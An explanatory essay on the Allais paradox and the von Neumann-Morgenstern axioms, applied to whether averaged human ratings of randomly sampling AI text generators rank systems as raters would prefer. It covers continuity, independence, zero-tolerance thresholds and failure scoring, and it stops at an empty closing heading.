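# The Allais paradox and averaged human scores of AI systems with random outputs

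## What an averaged score assumes about the people who give it

In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais introduced what is now called the Allais paradox. Given two related pairs of gambles, many people make a combination of choices that conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. Decision theorists still disagree about what to conclude from this. The paradox also bears on the evaluation of AI systems by raters (people who score or compare outputs). Many systems that write or translate text produce their answers partly at random, so choosing between two of them means choosing between two gambles over answers. The usual evaluation averages raters' scores of single answers. That average is a reliable guide to which system people prefer only if people rank gambles as expected utility theory requires.

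Human evaluation of machine translation commonly produces a single aggregated quality score per system, according to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026). In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), for example, professional translators scored Japanese translations of 97 English segments from 0 to 100, and the researchers ranked nine machine systems and a human translator by mean score. When raters saw one translation at a time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 80.4, a system named Algharb 80.1, and the last-placed system 58.0. When they saw two at once, the top two changed places. When the top scores are this close, a small mismatch between the average and what people want could determine which system ranks first.

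Evaluators can question raters in three ways. They can ask for a score on each single output and average the scores. They can show one output from each system and ask which is better. Or they can show several outputs from each system and ask for a judgement of the systems themselves. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) reported that a large majority of human evaluations scored single outputs and that comparing pairs had fallen out of favour. That has since changed outside translation, and Zouhar and colleagues describe comparison as the dominant method there. Some evaluations use both scores and comparisons. In the one that *Command A* (2025) describes, annotators scored each of two completions from 1 to 5, then said which they preferred. The developers turned the preferences into a win rate, counting each tie as half a win.

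### AI systems as lotteries

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to 1. The outcomes can be anything, including pieces of text. Two lotteries can be combined into a third, called a mixture. *Choice under Uncertainty* (Levin, 2006), a set of economics lecture notes, describes a mixture as a two-step process in which the flip of a weighted coin determines which lottery to use, and that lottery then determines the outcome. The mixture that gives lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise is written pX + (1 − p)Z.

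*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) works through a case with three outcomes. One lottery gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the coin picks the first lottery with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, the chance of the first outcome is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two outcomes. The result is an ordinary lottery, and its probabilities don't show that a coin was used.

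A text generator fits the definition, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out. For a fixed prompt, the system has some probability of producing each possible text. Prompts vary too, so the system as a whole is a lottery whose prizes are lotteries: first a draw of the prompt, then a draw of the text. If the evaluator knows how often each prompt comes up, the two stages collapse into one:

P(output) = Σ P(prompt) × P(output | prompt), summed over all prompts.

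Suppose 70% of prompts ask for a summary and 30% for a poem, and a system writes a good summary 90% of the time and a good poem 50% of the time. Its chance of a good output is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The same model would be a different lottery with a different mix of prompts or different sampling settings. For example, lowering the temperature makes the sampling less random, which can change the mean score as well as the spread.

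Collapsing the stages assumes that people care only about the overall chances of good and bad output. Suppose a fifth of requests are for poems. A system that fails on every poem and a system that fails at random on a fifth of all requests then give the same chances. A user might still prefer the one that fails on poems, because she can learn to stop asking it for them. Counting the prompt as part of the outcome distinguishes the two systems. It is also the safer convention, since the same text can be a fine answer to one prompt and useless for another.

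### Utility and the four axioms

The utility of an outcome is a number for how good a person finds it. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability:

U(X) = Σ X(o) u(o),

where X(o) is the probability that lottery X gives outcome o, and u(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how to obtain such numbers from a person's preferences. If someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the chances until she finds it exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, which is only a change of units. The method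 would work as well for a bad, a middling and an excellent answer from a chatbot, but evaluators hardly ever use it, so a rater who gives an answer 75 out of 100 has usually not said which gambles she would swap it for.

All this presupposes that people rank lotteries by expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Below, X ≽ Y means that the person finds X at least as good as Y, and X ∼ Y means that she finds them equally good.

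| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | She can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good. |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Her preferences do not run in a circle. |
| Continuity | If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ∼ Y for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the best and the worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the one in between. |
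| Independence | X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p above 0 and up to 1 | Mixing two lotteries in equal proportion with the same third lottery does not change which she prefers. |

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she finds X at least as good as Y exactly when U(X) ≥ U(Y). The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, so a + bu represents the same preferences for any a and any positive b. Li has written the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step.

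Levin's short proof makes it easy to see where independence is used. Let B be the best available lottery and W the worst. By continuity, any lottery X is exactly as good as some mixture of B and W, with weight λ(X) on B. By independence, more weight on B is always better, so each lottery has only one such weight, and the person choosing prefers the lottery with the larger weight. This makes λ a utility function. To see that it is an *expected* utility, take a mixture pX + (1 − p)Y. By independence, we can replace X and Y with their equally good mixtures of B and W without changing how good the whole is. The result is a lottery between B and W with weight pλ(X) + (1 − p)λ(Y) on B. The utility of a mixture is therefore the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. Levin calls this linearity the defining property of expected utility.

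In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) compare independence to a cancellation law. Whatever two lotteries have in common drops out of the comparison, as equal terms drop out of an equation. They say continuity is why one number per lottery is enough.

The most important point for evaluation is that expected utility can describe only people whose preferences satisfy all four axioms. If a person's preferences break an axiom, no assignment of utilities to outcomes yields expected utilities that match those preferences, so choosing different numbers for the outcomes can't fix the problem.

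### The arithmetic of an average

The averaged score of a system has the same form as an expected utility, with scores in place of utilities. Let s(o) be the score that raters give to output o, and let S(X) = Σ X(o) s(o), the value that the mean settles towards as the sample of outputs grows. For a mixture of system X with a third system Z,

S(pX + (1 − p)Z) = Σ [pX(o) + (1 − p)Z(o)] s(o) = pS(X) + (1 − p)S(Z).

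The averaged score of a mixture is the mixture of the averaged scores. Writing the same line for system Y and subtracting, the terms for Z cancel:

S(pX + (1 − p)Z) − S(pY + (1 − p)Z) = p[S(X) − S(Y)].

As long as p is above 0, the right-hand side has the same sign as S(X) − S(Y). Mixing the same share of any third system into both X and Y therefore narrows the gap between their scores but never changes their order, as the independence axiom requires. This follows from how averages work, whatever the scores mean and whoever gave them. The other three axioms hold too, because averages are numbers. Any two can be compared, if one is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third then the first is higher than the third, and mixing a high one with a low one can produce any value in between. An evaluator who ranks by averages has in effect decided in advance that the ranking will look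 like that of a person who satisfies all four axioms.

In an invented example, every answer from system X scores 80. System Y gives an answer that scores 98 four times in five and a useless answer that scores 0 one time in five. A company then puts each system behind a router that sends some requests, chosen at random, to a third system.

| Set-up | Average with X | Average with Y | Lead of X |
|---|---|---|---|
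| System alone | 80 | 78.4 | 1.6 |
| Half of requests go to a system averaging 60 | 70 | 69.2 | 0.8 |
| Three quarters of requests go to a system that always scores 0 | 20 | 19.6 | 0.4 |

X leads in every row, as it must. In the bottom row, X gives the user a usable answer 25% of the time and Y does so 20% of the time, though Y's usable answers are better. Someone who insisted on X when it never failed might well prefer Y here, where both set-ups fail most of the time, and accept a failure rate five percentage points higher in exchange for better answers. But no way of scoring the outputs can give X the higher average in the top row and Y the higher average in the bottom one.

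The ranking of the same two systems also depends on what raters are asked. If they compare one output of X with one output of Y, Y wins 80% of the pairs, because it scores 98 to X's 80 four times in five, so a ranking by win rate puts Y first. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a system can win most pairs and still be liked less if it sometimes fails catastrophically. They also see no canonical way for a person to turn preferences about outputs into a preference about systems. One rater may go by which system wins more often, and another may compare the worst output of each.

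Statisticians have their own reasons for averaging, and these are sound as far as they go. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, treats a model's result as depending on two draws, one of the question and one of the answer, and splits the total variance accordingly:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, and prediction variance because the model answers the same question differently each time. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction variance adds more noise to the difference between their scores than data variance does. Averaging several answers per question therefore gives a much more precise estimate of the mean difference. That precision doesn't establish that the mean is the right thing to estimate, since a user who gets one answer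 at a time may care how much the answers vary.

### Three conditions on the raters

An evaluator can count on averaged scores to order systems as the raters themselves would if three separate conditions hold:

1. Each rater ranks systems by expected utility, which by the theorem means that her preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms.
2. Each rater's scores are a linear function of her utility: s(o) = a + b·u(o), with b positive.
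3. Different raters' scales are comparable, so that one point from one rater stands for as much utility as one point from another.

For a single rater, expected utility and linear scores are enough for the average score to rank systems as the rater would. Substituting a + b·u(o) for s(o) in the formula for the average gives S(X) = a + b·U(X), which rises and falls with U(X). Failures of the conditions matter less when the systems are far apart. If every output of one system is better than every output of the other, almost any sensible ranking method puts the better system first.

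Scores can put all outputs in the right order and still give the wrong result when averaged, if they are not linear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 60%. The walker most prefers staying dry without carrying the umbrella, then carrying it, then getting wet. If these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are worth 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The better choice changes even though both scales put the outcomes in the same order.

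Equal differences in score may not matter equally to everyone who uses the output. On the scale that Zouhar and colleagues gave their translators, a score of 65 to 80 means the translation needs light proofreading, 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision, and 25 to 40 means it needs a major rewrite. A publisher with editors may value equal steps on that scale roughly equally, but for someone who will print the translation unread, the drop from 70 to 50 could matter a great deal and the drop from 50 to 30 hardly at all.

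Averaging scores from more than one rater assumes that their scores are comparable. The theorem doesn't fix the unit of each person's utility, so it gives no way to convert one person's units into another's. A rater who spreads her scores over the whole scale influences the mean more than one who stays between 70 and 80, whether or not she cares more. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) shows that decisions based on averaging over different utility functions are sensitive to the arbitrary choice of how to write each function down.

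A dislike of risk, however, is compatible with ranking by expected utility. Suppose system X is replaced with a steadier, slightly worse system whose answers all score 75, and a rater prefers it to system Y, which averages 78.4. Her preference contradicts the averages but fits expected utility. If a useless answer has a utility of 0 and a 98-point answer has a utility of 1, Y has an expected utility of 0.8, so she only needs to value a 75-point answer at more than 0.8. Her scores are then not linear in her utility, since 75 is about 77% of the way from 0 to 98, but a better scale could in principle correct for that.

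As in Allais's problem, we need a second choice to tell whether she ranks by expected utility at all. We can ask her again after sending three quarters of requests to the useless system in both cases. The steady set-up's expected utility falls from above 0.8 to above 0.2, and the set-up with Y now has exactly 0.2, so she should still prefer the steady one. If she switches to Y, and the switch is a settled preference and not a slip, then no utility function fits both answers and no correction to the rating scale will make the average agree with both.

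## The Allais choices and the axiom they break

Allais's own problem also asks for two choices, with the same change made to both options in between, but its prizes are money. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, gives the 1953 version in millions of French francs:

| | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First choice: B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
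| Second choice: C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Second choice: D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people choose A and then D. A makes them rich for certain, and B puts that at risk. In the second choice they will probably get nothing either way, and 10% looks much the same as 11%, so they choose the larger prize.

Choosing A can maximize expected utility, even though B pays 139 million francs on average. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, A has the higher expected utility for anyone whose utility for 100 million francs is more than 10/11 of her utility for 500 million. But the same person should then choose C.

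To see why, write u(100) for the utility of 100 million francs, and so on. Choosing A over B means that

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing D over C means that

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100).

This inequality is the reverse of the previous one. The derivation holds for any values of u(0), u(100) and u(500), so no utility function allows both A and D. The same reasoning rules out B with C, so only A with C or B with D can be consistent with a utility function.

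The algebra shows that at least one of the four axioms has to go. To find out which, Mongin introduces an extra lottery, L, that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10, the four options become mixtures:

- A = 0.11 (100 for certain) + 0.89 (100 for certain)
- B = 0.11 L + 0.89 (100 for certain)
- C = 0.11 (100 for certain) + 0.89 (nothing)
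- D = 0.11 L + 0.89 (nothing)

Both choices are now between 100 million and L, each mixed in the same proportion with an outcome the two options share. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer 100 million to L, and anyone who prefers D to C must prefer L to 100 million. The two problems differ only in the shared outcome, which is why this is called the "common consequence version". The argument does not use continuity.

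The rewriting assumes that people treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. Mongin points out that someone who gives the Allais answers might be rejecting this assumption, independence, or both. Most decision theorists blame independence, partly because keeping the assumption makes it easier to build an alternative theory. An evaluator makes the same assumption when she combines the draw of a prompt and the draw of a text into one lottery.

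### The common ratio version

Allais also devised a problem in which the second choice scales down the chances of winning. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) uses an example of this kind from a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People first choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects took the certain 3,000 in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second.

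Since the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, we can set u(0) = 0. The first answer then means that

u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000),

and the second that

0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000).

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

These choices also violate the independence axiom. Each option in the second choice is an option from the first, mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. In general, the safer option in the first choice pays x with probability p, the riskier one pays a larger sum y with a smaller probability q, and the second choice multiplies both probabilities by the same fraction. This multiplies the difference in expected utility between the two options by that fraction, so their order stays the same.

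### The probability triangle

Both versions have only three possible outcomes, so every lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome, and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best. The middle outcome gets the remaining probability, so it needs no axis. The middle outcome is certain at the corner where the axes meet, the worst is certain at the right-hand corner, and the best is certain at the top corner.

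An indifference line joins lotteries that a person finds equally good. Let the utilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes be w, m and b. A lottery at the point (x, y) has expected utility

xw + (1 − x − y)m + yb = m − x(m − w) + y(b − m).

To keep expected utility constant, a step to the right must be matched by a step up that is (m − w)/(b − m) times as large. This ratio is the slope of the indifference line. It contains neither x nor y, so it is the same everywhere in the triangle, and the indifference lines are straight and parallel. The more a person fears the worst outcome relative to how much she wants the best, the steeper her lines are.

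In Allais's problem, A is at (0, 0), B at (0.01, 0.10), C at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.90, 0.10). The moves from A to B and from C to D are both 0.01 to the right and 0.10 up, a slope of 10. Someone whose indifference lines are steeper than 10 prefers A and C, and someone with flatter lines prefers B and D. To prefer A and D, a person needs lines steeper than 10 near the corner where the axes meet and flatter than 10 near the right-hand corner. The lines may still be straight, but they must fan out rather than run parallel.

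Kahneman and Tversky's example looks similar. The certain 3,000 is at (0, 0) and the 80% chance of 4,000 is at (0.2, 0.8). The other two options are at (0.75, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). The line joining each pair has a slope of 4, and the second pair is a quarter as far apart as the first.

If the outcomes are failed, good and excellent answers, the slope is the number of extra excellent answers a person wants in return for one extra failure, when both replace good answers. Averaging scores makes that number the same for every system. A person with Allais preferences wants more than ten excellent answers per failure from a system that otherwise never fails, but accepts fewer than ten from one that fails most of the time.

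### The same choices between AI systems

Suppose a steady system always gives a good answer, while an uneven one gives excellent answers 10% of the time, good answers 89% of the time and failed answers 1% of the time. A hospital sending the answers to patients might well pick the steady system. Now suppose the 89% of good answers common to both systems become failed answers. The steady system then gives a good answer 11% of the time, the uneven one gives an excellent answer 10% of the time, and both otherwise fail. The hospital might now prefer the uneven system, since staff will have to throw away most of the output either way.

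Let a good answer score 80 and a failed one 0. The averages depend on what an excellent answer scores:

| | Steady system | Uneven system, excellent = 85 | Uneven system, excellent = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 89% good | 80 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Shared 89% failed | 8.8 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

The gap between the systems' average scores is the same in both rows, whatever score an excellent answer gets. The order of the systems changes in both rows when that score passes 88, so the averages can't reproduce the hospital's switch.

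This swap could happen in practice if two systems passed the same 89% of requests to one outside tool, such as a search engine, that gives good results when it works and useless ones when it breaks. People's choices about money don't settle whether real raters would prefer a different system in each case.

### Savage, Allais and the rational person

In May 1952, France's national research centre held a conference in Paris on decisions under risk. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, presented a new set of axioms for expected utility, and Allais attacked the theory. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reports that Allais asked Savage during a lunch break to make two choices between gambles, and that Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms.

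Hardly anyone at the conference defended expected utility as a description of how people behave. The American economist Paul Samuelson said there that he had given up on its empirical validity. Mongin shows from the proceedings that the debate was about whether a *rational* person should follow the theory, and that Allais meant his problem to contribute to that debate. Counting how many people choose A and D could not have settled that question.

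Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, recalls choosing A and D, and explains why he changed his mind. His version uses prizes of $500,000 and $2,500,000. He imagined a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which determines the prize. In units of $100,000, the prizes are:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
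| D | 0 | 25 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference whether he chose A or B, or C or D. He therefore thought only about tickets 1 to 11, where A is identical to C and B to D. In both problems, the question was then whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he settled on A and C.

Savage called the idea behind this the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. He should buy it without waiting to find out. Savage still felt drawn to D, but he thought he had corrected an error by giving it up. He compared himself to a man who adds a radio to a new car because $93.85 seems small next to $2,134.56, though he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. In the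 same way, the difference between an 11% and a 10% chance seems small next to an 89% chance of nothing, though it is the same one ticket in a hundred that made B look dangerous.

Allais thought there was no error to correct. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science* (1988), he called the paradox "paradoxical in appearance only" and attributed it to a preference for security close to certainty. Ticket 1 can be worth more in the first problem because it completes a guarantee there, whereas in the second it slightly raises a poor chance. Allais also objected that expected utility neglects how psychological values are spread around their mean, which he considered the central element of the psychology of risk. Savage answered objections of this kind by saying that anyone who accepts the axioms has already agreed that the spread of utilities doesn't matter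 separately. That is correct, but it won't persuade someone who disputes the axioms.

Mongin finds a second and more general argument in Allais's 1953 article, that the chances in a lottery can complement one another. An 11% chance of 100 million means one thing when the other 89% also brings 100 million, and another when it brings nothing. This argument doesn't need certainty. The French engineer Georges Morlat had given the conference an example with no certain option at all:

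| | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0 |
| First choice, riskier | 2% | 48% | 0 | 50% |
| Second choice, safer | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Morlat reported that many reasonable people pick the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, which breaks independence just as choosing A and D does. This matters for AI systems because hardly any of them can be guaranteed never to fail.

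Savage's side can reply that the outcomes of a lottery don't complement each other the way a left shoe complements a right shoe, because a person only ever receives one outcome. Samuelson had argued similarly at the conference that if an event would bring the same result under both options, what happens in that event can't be a reason to prefer either. Allais answered that this means judging a lottery after some of the uncertainty has been resolved, whereas the person has to choose before any of it has.

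Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that Savage's table also has a technical weakness. Savage could have given the $2,500,000 prizes in D to tickets 91 to 100. D would have had the same probabilities, but the two problems would no longer have been identical on tickets 1 to 11. This objection matters only to someone who cares which tickets win. Anyone who thinks that only the probabilities matter should find the two forms of D equally good, so Savage's argument still works for them. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) therefore suggests refocusing the debate on transitivity and on the assumption that only the probabilities matter.

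A later argument for independence is that people whose preferences violate it can lose money by trading on those preferences. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that defends the Allais answers, credits the argument's strongest form to a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Suppose someone with the common preferences in Kahneman and Tversky's example holds a ticket that has a 25% chance of getting through a first draw and then pays 3,000. She pays a small fee to swap it for a ticket that gives her an 80% chance of 4,000 after the same draw, because she prefers an overall 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If she gets through the draw, she prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, so she pays another fee to swap back. She then has her original ticket but has paid two fees.

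She can avoid this by making a plan and keeping to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. She then refuses the second swap and pays only once. The essay's conclusion that a person can violate independence without being open to exploitation seems right. But resolute choice has a drawback. Because of a draw that is already over, she has to turn down a guaranteed 3,000 that she would now rather have.

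Neither side has a decisive argument. Mongin concludes that giving great weight to certainty is neither rational nor irrational if rationality only means consistent choice. This defends people who choose A and D against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that choosing A and C is irrational. Savage accepted that a person who still preferred A and D after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the principle. Dietrich and colleagues find Savage's reasoning coherent, but they deny that it entitles economists to treat other people's Allais answers as mistakes. The same largely applies to an evaluator when a rater gives those answers and stands by them.

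Changing what counts as an outcome can also reconcile the Allais answers with the axioms. Getting nothing after turning down a certain 3,000 may be worse than getting nothing after losing a long shot. Koch and colleagues let the value of an outcome depend on what the other option would have paid, so that it can include regret. If the aversion to regret is strong enough and the two options are drawn independently, their formula gives both common answers in Kahneman and Tversky's example. Preferences over these richer outcomes still satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Savage considered some such reinterpretations quite acceptable, but warned that others are so strained that they make the theory empty.

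A richer description of the outcome can be natural for AI systems. If a user knows that every answer will be good, she can stop checking them. If one in a hundred fails, she may have to check them all, and if nine in ten fail, she will have to check them whichever system she uses. A good answer is worth more to her if she can use it without checking it. Her preferences between systems might satisfy all four axioms once the outcome includes the checking, but a rater who scores only the text gives the answer the same score in both cases.

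## Continuity, and what would violate it

The Allais choices don't conflict with continuity, the axiom that some mixture of the best and the worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the one in between. Mongin derives the contradiction from independence without using continuity, so giving up continuity would not help someone who wants to keep both choices.

The leading theories that economists built to fit the Allais answers keep continuity and weaken independence. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) assume that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and show that rank-dependent utility, weighted utility, disappointment aversion and cautious expected utility can each produce the common answers. Weighted utility and disappointment aversion belong to a wider family of models in which a mixture of two lotteries always ranks between them. In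 *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, Ozbek (2024) notes that economists have used this property to build theories that fit both versions of the Allais problem.

Disappointment aversion, which the economist Faruk Gul proposed in 1991, shows how this works. An outcome is disappointing if it is worse than the lottery as a whole, and disappointing outcomes get extra weight. Suppose they count double, and let nothing be worth 0, 100 million francs 0.87 and 500 million 1. In B, only getting nothing is disappointing, so B is worth

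(0.10 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.87) / (0.10 + 0.89 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.866,

which is just below the 0.87 of A. The same calculation gives 0.051 for C and 0.053 for D, so this person chooses A and D. Yet her preferences are continuous. A lottery that pays 500 million with probability p and otherwise nothing is worth p/(2 − p) to her, which rises from 0 to 1 without a gap. It passes 0.87 when p is about 0.93, and at that point the lottery is exactly as good as a certain 100 million.

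### The two versions of the 2022 paper

In the first version of their paper, from May 2022, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wrote that continuity was unlikely to hold for people judging text generators, but they argued for this in a remark about independence. In the revised version, they still list continuity among the axioms but no longer claim that it is likely to fail.

The revised argument is only about independence. Suppose a person prefers system X to system Y, and neither ever produces offensive text. We then mix each with a system Z that sometimes does. If she finds both mixtures unusable, she no longer prefers one to the other. This violates independence, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say. This kind of attitude can also violate continuity, as the first version argued, but the two axioms need separate arguments, and much of what looks like zero tolerance violates neither.

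### Zero tolerance and thresholds

Let E be an excellent system that never produces offensive text, P a plain system that never does, and O a system that always does. A rater prefers E to P and P to O. She considers any system with any chance of producing offensive text unusable, and all unusable systems equally bad.

Continuity requires some p for which pE + (1 − p)O ∼ P. If p is 1, the mixture is E, which is better than P. If p is below 1, the mixture is sometimes offensive, which makes it as bad as O and therefore worse than P. No value of p works, so continuity fails.

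Independence requires her to still prefer E to P after each is mixed half and half with O. But both mixtures are unusable, so she finds them equally bad and violates independence too.

A fixed tolerance threshold has the same effect. Suppose the rater accepts up to one offensive answer in 1,000, ranks acceptable systems by average quality, and finds all other systems equally unusable. Let E be worth 100, P 80, and O, the offensive answer, 0. Mixtures of E and O are worth at least 99.9 if they contain up to 0.1% of O and are unusable if they contain more, so none is exactly as good as P. Half-and-half mixtures with O are all unusable, as before, so independence fails as well. A higher threshold moves the gap down but doesn't close it. If she accepts up to 30% offensive answers, the usable mixtures are worth at least 70, so none matches a clean system worth 50.

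Some people with zero tolerance still satisfy independence. Suppose a rater always prefers the system with the lower chance of offensive output, and considers average quality only to break ties. Unlike the first rater, she thinks one offensive answer in a million is better than one in a thousand. She violates continuity, because every mixture of E with some of O is offensive more often than P. But mixing two systems with the same third system shrinks the differences in their rates of offensive output and average quality without reversing either, so her ranking stays the same, as independence requires. Decision theorists call such an ordering lexical, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary.

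| Preferences | Continuity | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, however costly a failure is | Holds | Holds |
| Allais choices that come from disappointment aversion | Holds | Fails |
| Lowest chance of offensive output first, then quality | Fails | Holds |
| Any chance of offensive output, or any above a threshold, makes a system unusable | Fails | Fails |

Taken literally, zero tolerance would rule out most modern text generators, because a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text a probability above zero. A rater who found all such models unusable would have no preference among them. If she does prefer some to others, she probably has a threshold in mind or considers offensive output very bad. Testing also couldn't show her that a system's failure rate was exactly zero. A system that fails once in 500 answers on average still has a 55%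 chance of producing 300 good ones in a row.

### Very bad failures and the floor of the scale

Now suppose that an excellent answer has a utility of 100, a plain one 80 and an offensive one −10,000. The mixture of E and O is exactly as good as P when

100p − 10,000(1 − p) = 80,

which gives p = 10,080/10,100, or about 0.998. This rater would accept a failure rate of up to about 0.2% to get excellent answers the rest of the time. In everyday use she might be hard to tell from someone with zero tolerance, but she ranks systems by expected utility and satisfies both axioms. In general, with F for the utility of a failure,

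tolerated failure rate = (E − P)/(E − F).

The problem arises when she has to score answers from 0 to 100. If she gives an offensive answer 0, the lowest score available, and the others 100 and 80, the formula gives a tolerated failure rate of 20/100, or 20%, about a hundred times what she would accept. An otherwise excellent system that is offensive 5% of the time averages 95 and beats the plain system's 80, even though its expected value by her own utilities is 95 − 500 = −405.

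This rater isn't irrational. Her scores just aren't a linear function of her utility, because the scale stops at 0 and her utility goes far below it. She could fix this by scoring the plain answer 99.8, but then the differences between acceptable answers would fit into a fraction of a point, and few raters would use a scale that way. It seems more practical to ask her what failure rate she would tolerate and use that rate to set a failure score below 0. If she would accept one failure in 1,000, the same formula gives F = 100 − 20/0.001 = −19,900. This assumes that her scores of 80 and 100 reflect her utilities.

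Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that averaging can be safe if no output can make a system unusable, for instance because only a limited set of users with bounded utility will use it. But bounded utility doesn't guarantee accurate scores. The rater in this example has utility bounded below at −10,000, and the averages are still badly misleading.

The same arithmetic weakens the first version's evidence against continuity, which was that firms deploy reliable template systems. These systems insert details into prewritten sentences. Suppose a template system always gives answers worth 80, and a generator gives answers worth 100 but fails 1% of the time. If a failure is worth −10,000 to a firm, the generator is worth 99 − 100 = −1, and a firm that maximizes expected utility picks the templates. If the failure rate falls to 0.1%, the generator is worth 89.9 and the firm should switch. A firm with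 zero tolerance for failures would keep the templates in both cases.

So if a firm prefers templates to a generator that fails noticeably often, we can't tell which kind of firm it is. We would need to see whether it still refuses generators at lower and lower failure rates. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that firms filter out offensive text because it could lead to public outcry, the loss of users or a lawsuit. These can be very expensive, but firms regularly accept small risks of all three, which fits a large but finite loss better than zero tolerance.

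### Why minus infinity is not a utility

The first version also advised evaluators to avoid outcomes with a utility of minus infinity. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't allow such outcomes in the first place, because its utility function gives every outcome a real number. If an offensive answer were worth minus infinity, then

100p + (1 − p)(−∞) = −∞

for every p below 1. A system that was offensive once in a billion answers would be exactly as bad as one that was never anything else. This is the zero tolerance that violates both axioms, written as if it were an expected utility. The difference between two such systems would be −∞ − (−∞), which has no defined value.

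Continuity holds automatically when utilities are real numbers. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, point out that any number between two others is a weighted average of them. If the three utilities are 10, 7 and 2, a gamble between 10 and 2 has an expected utility of 7 when the probability of 10 is (7 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 5/8. Replacing 2 with minus a trillion would bring the required probability very close to 1, but still below 1.

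### What a set of choices can show

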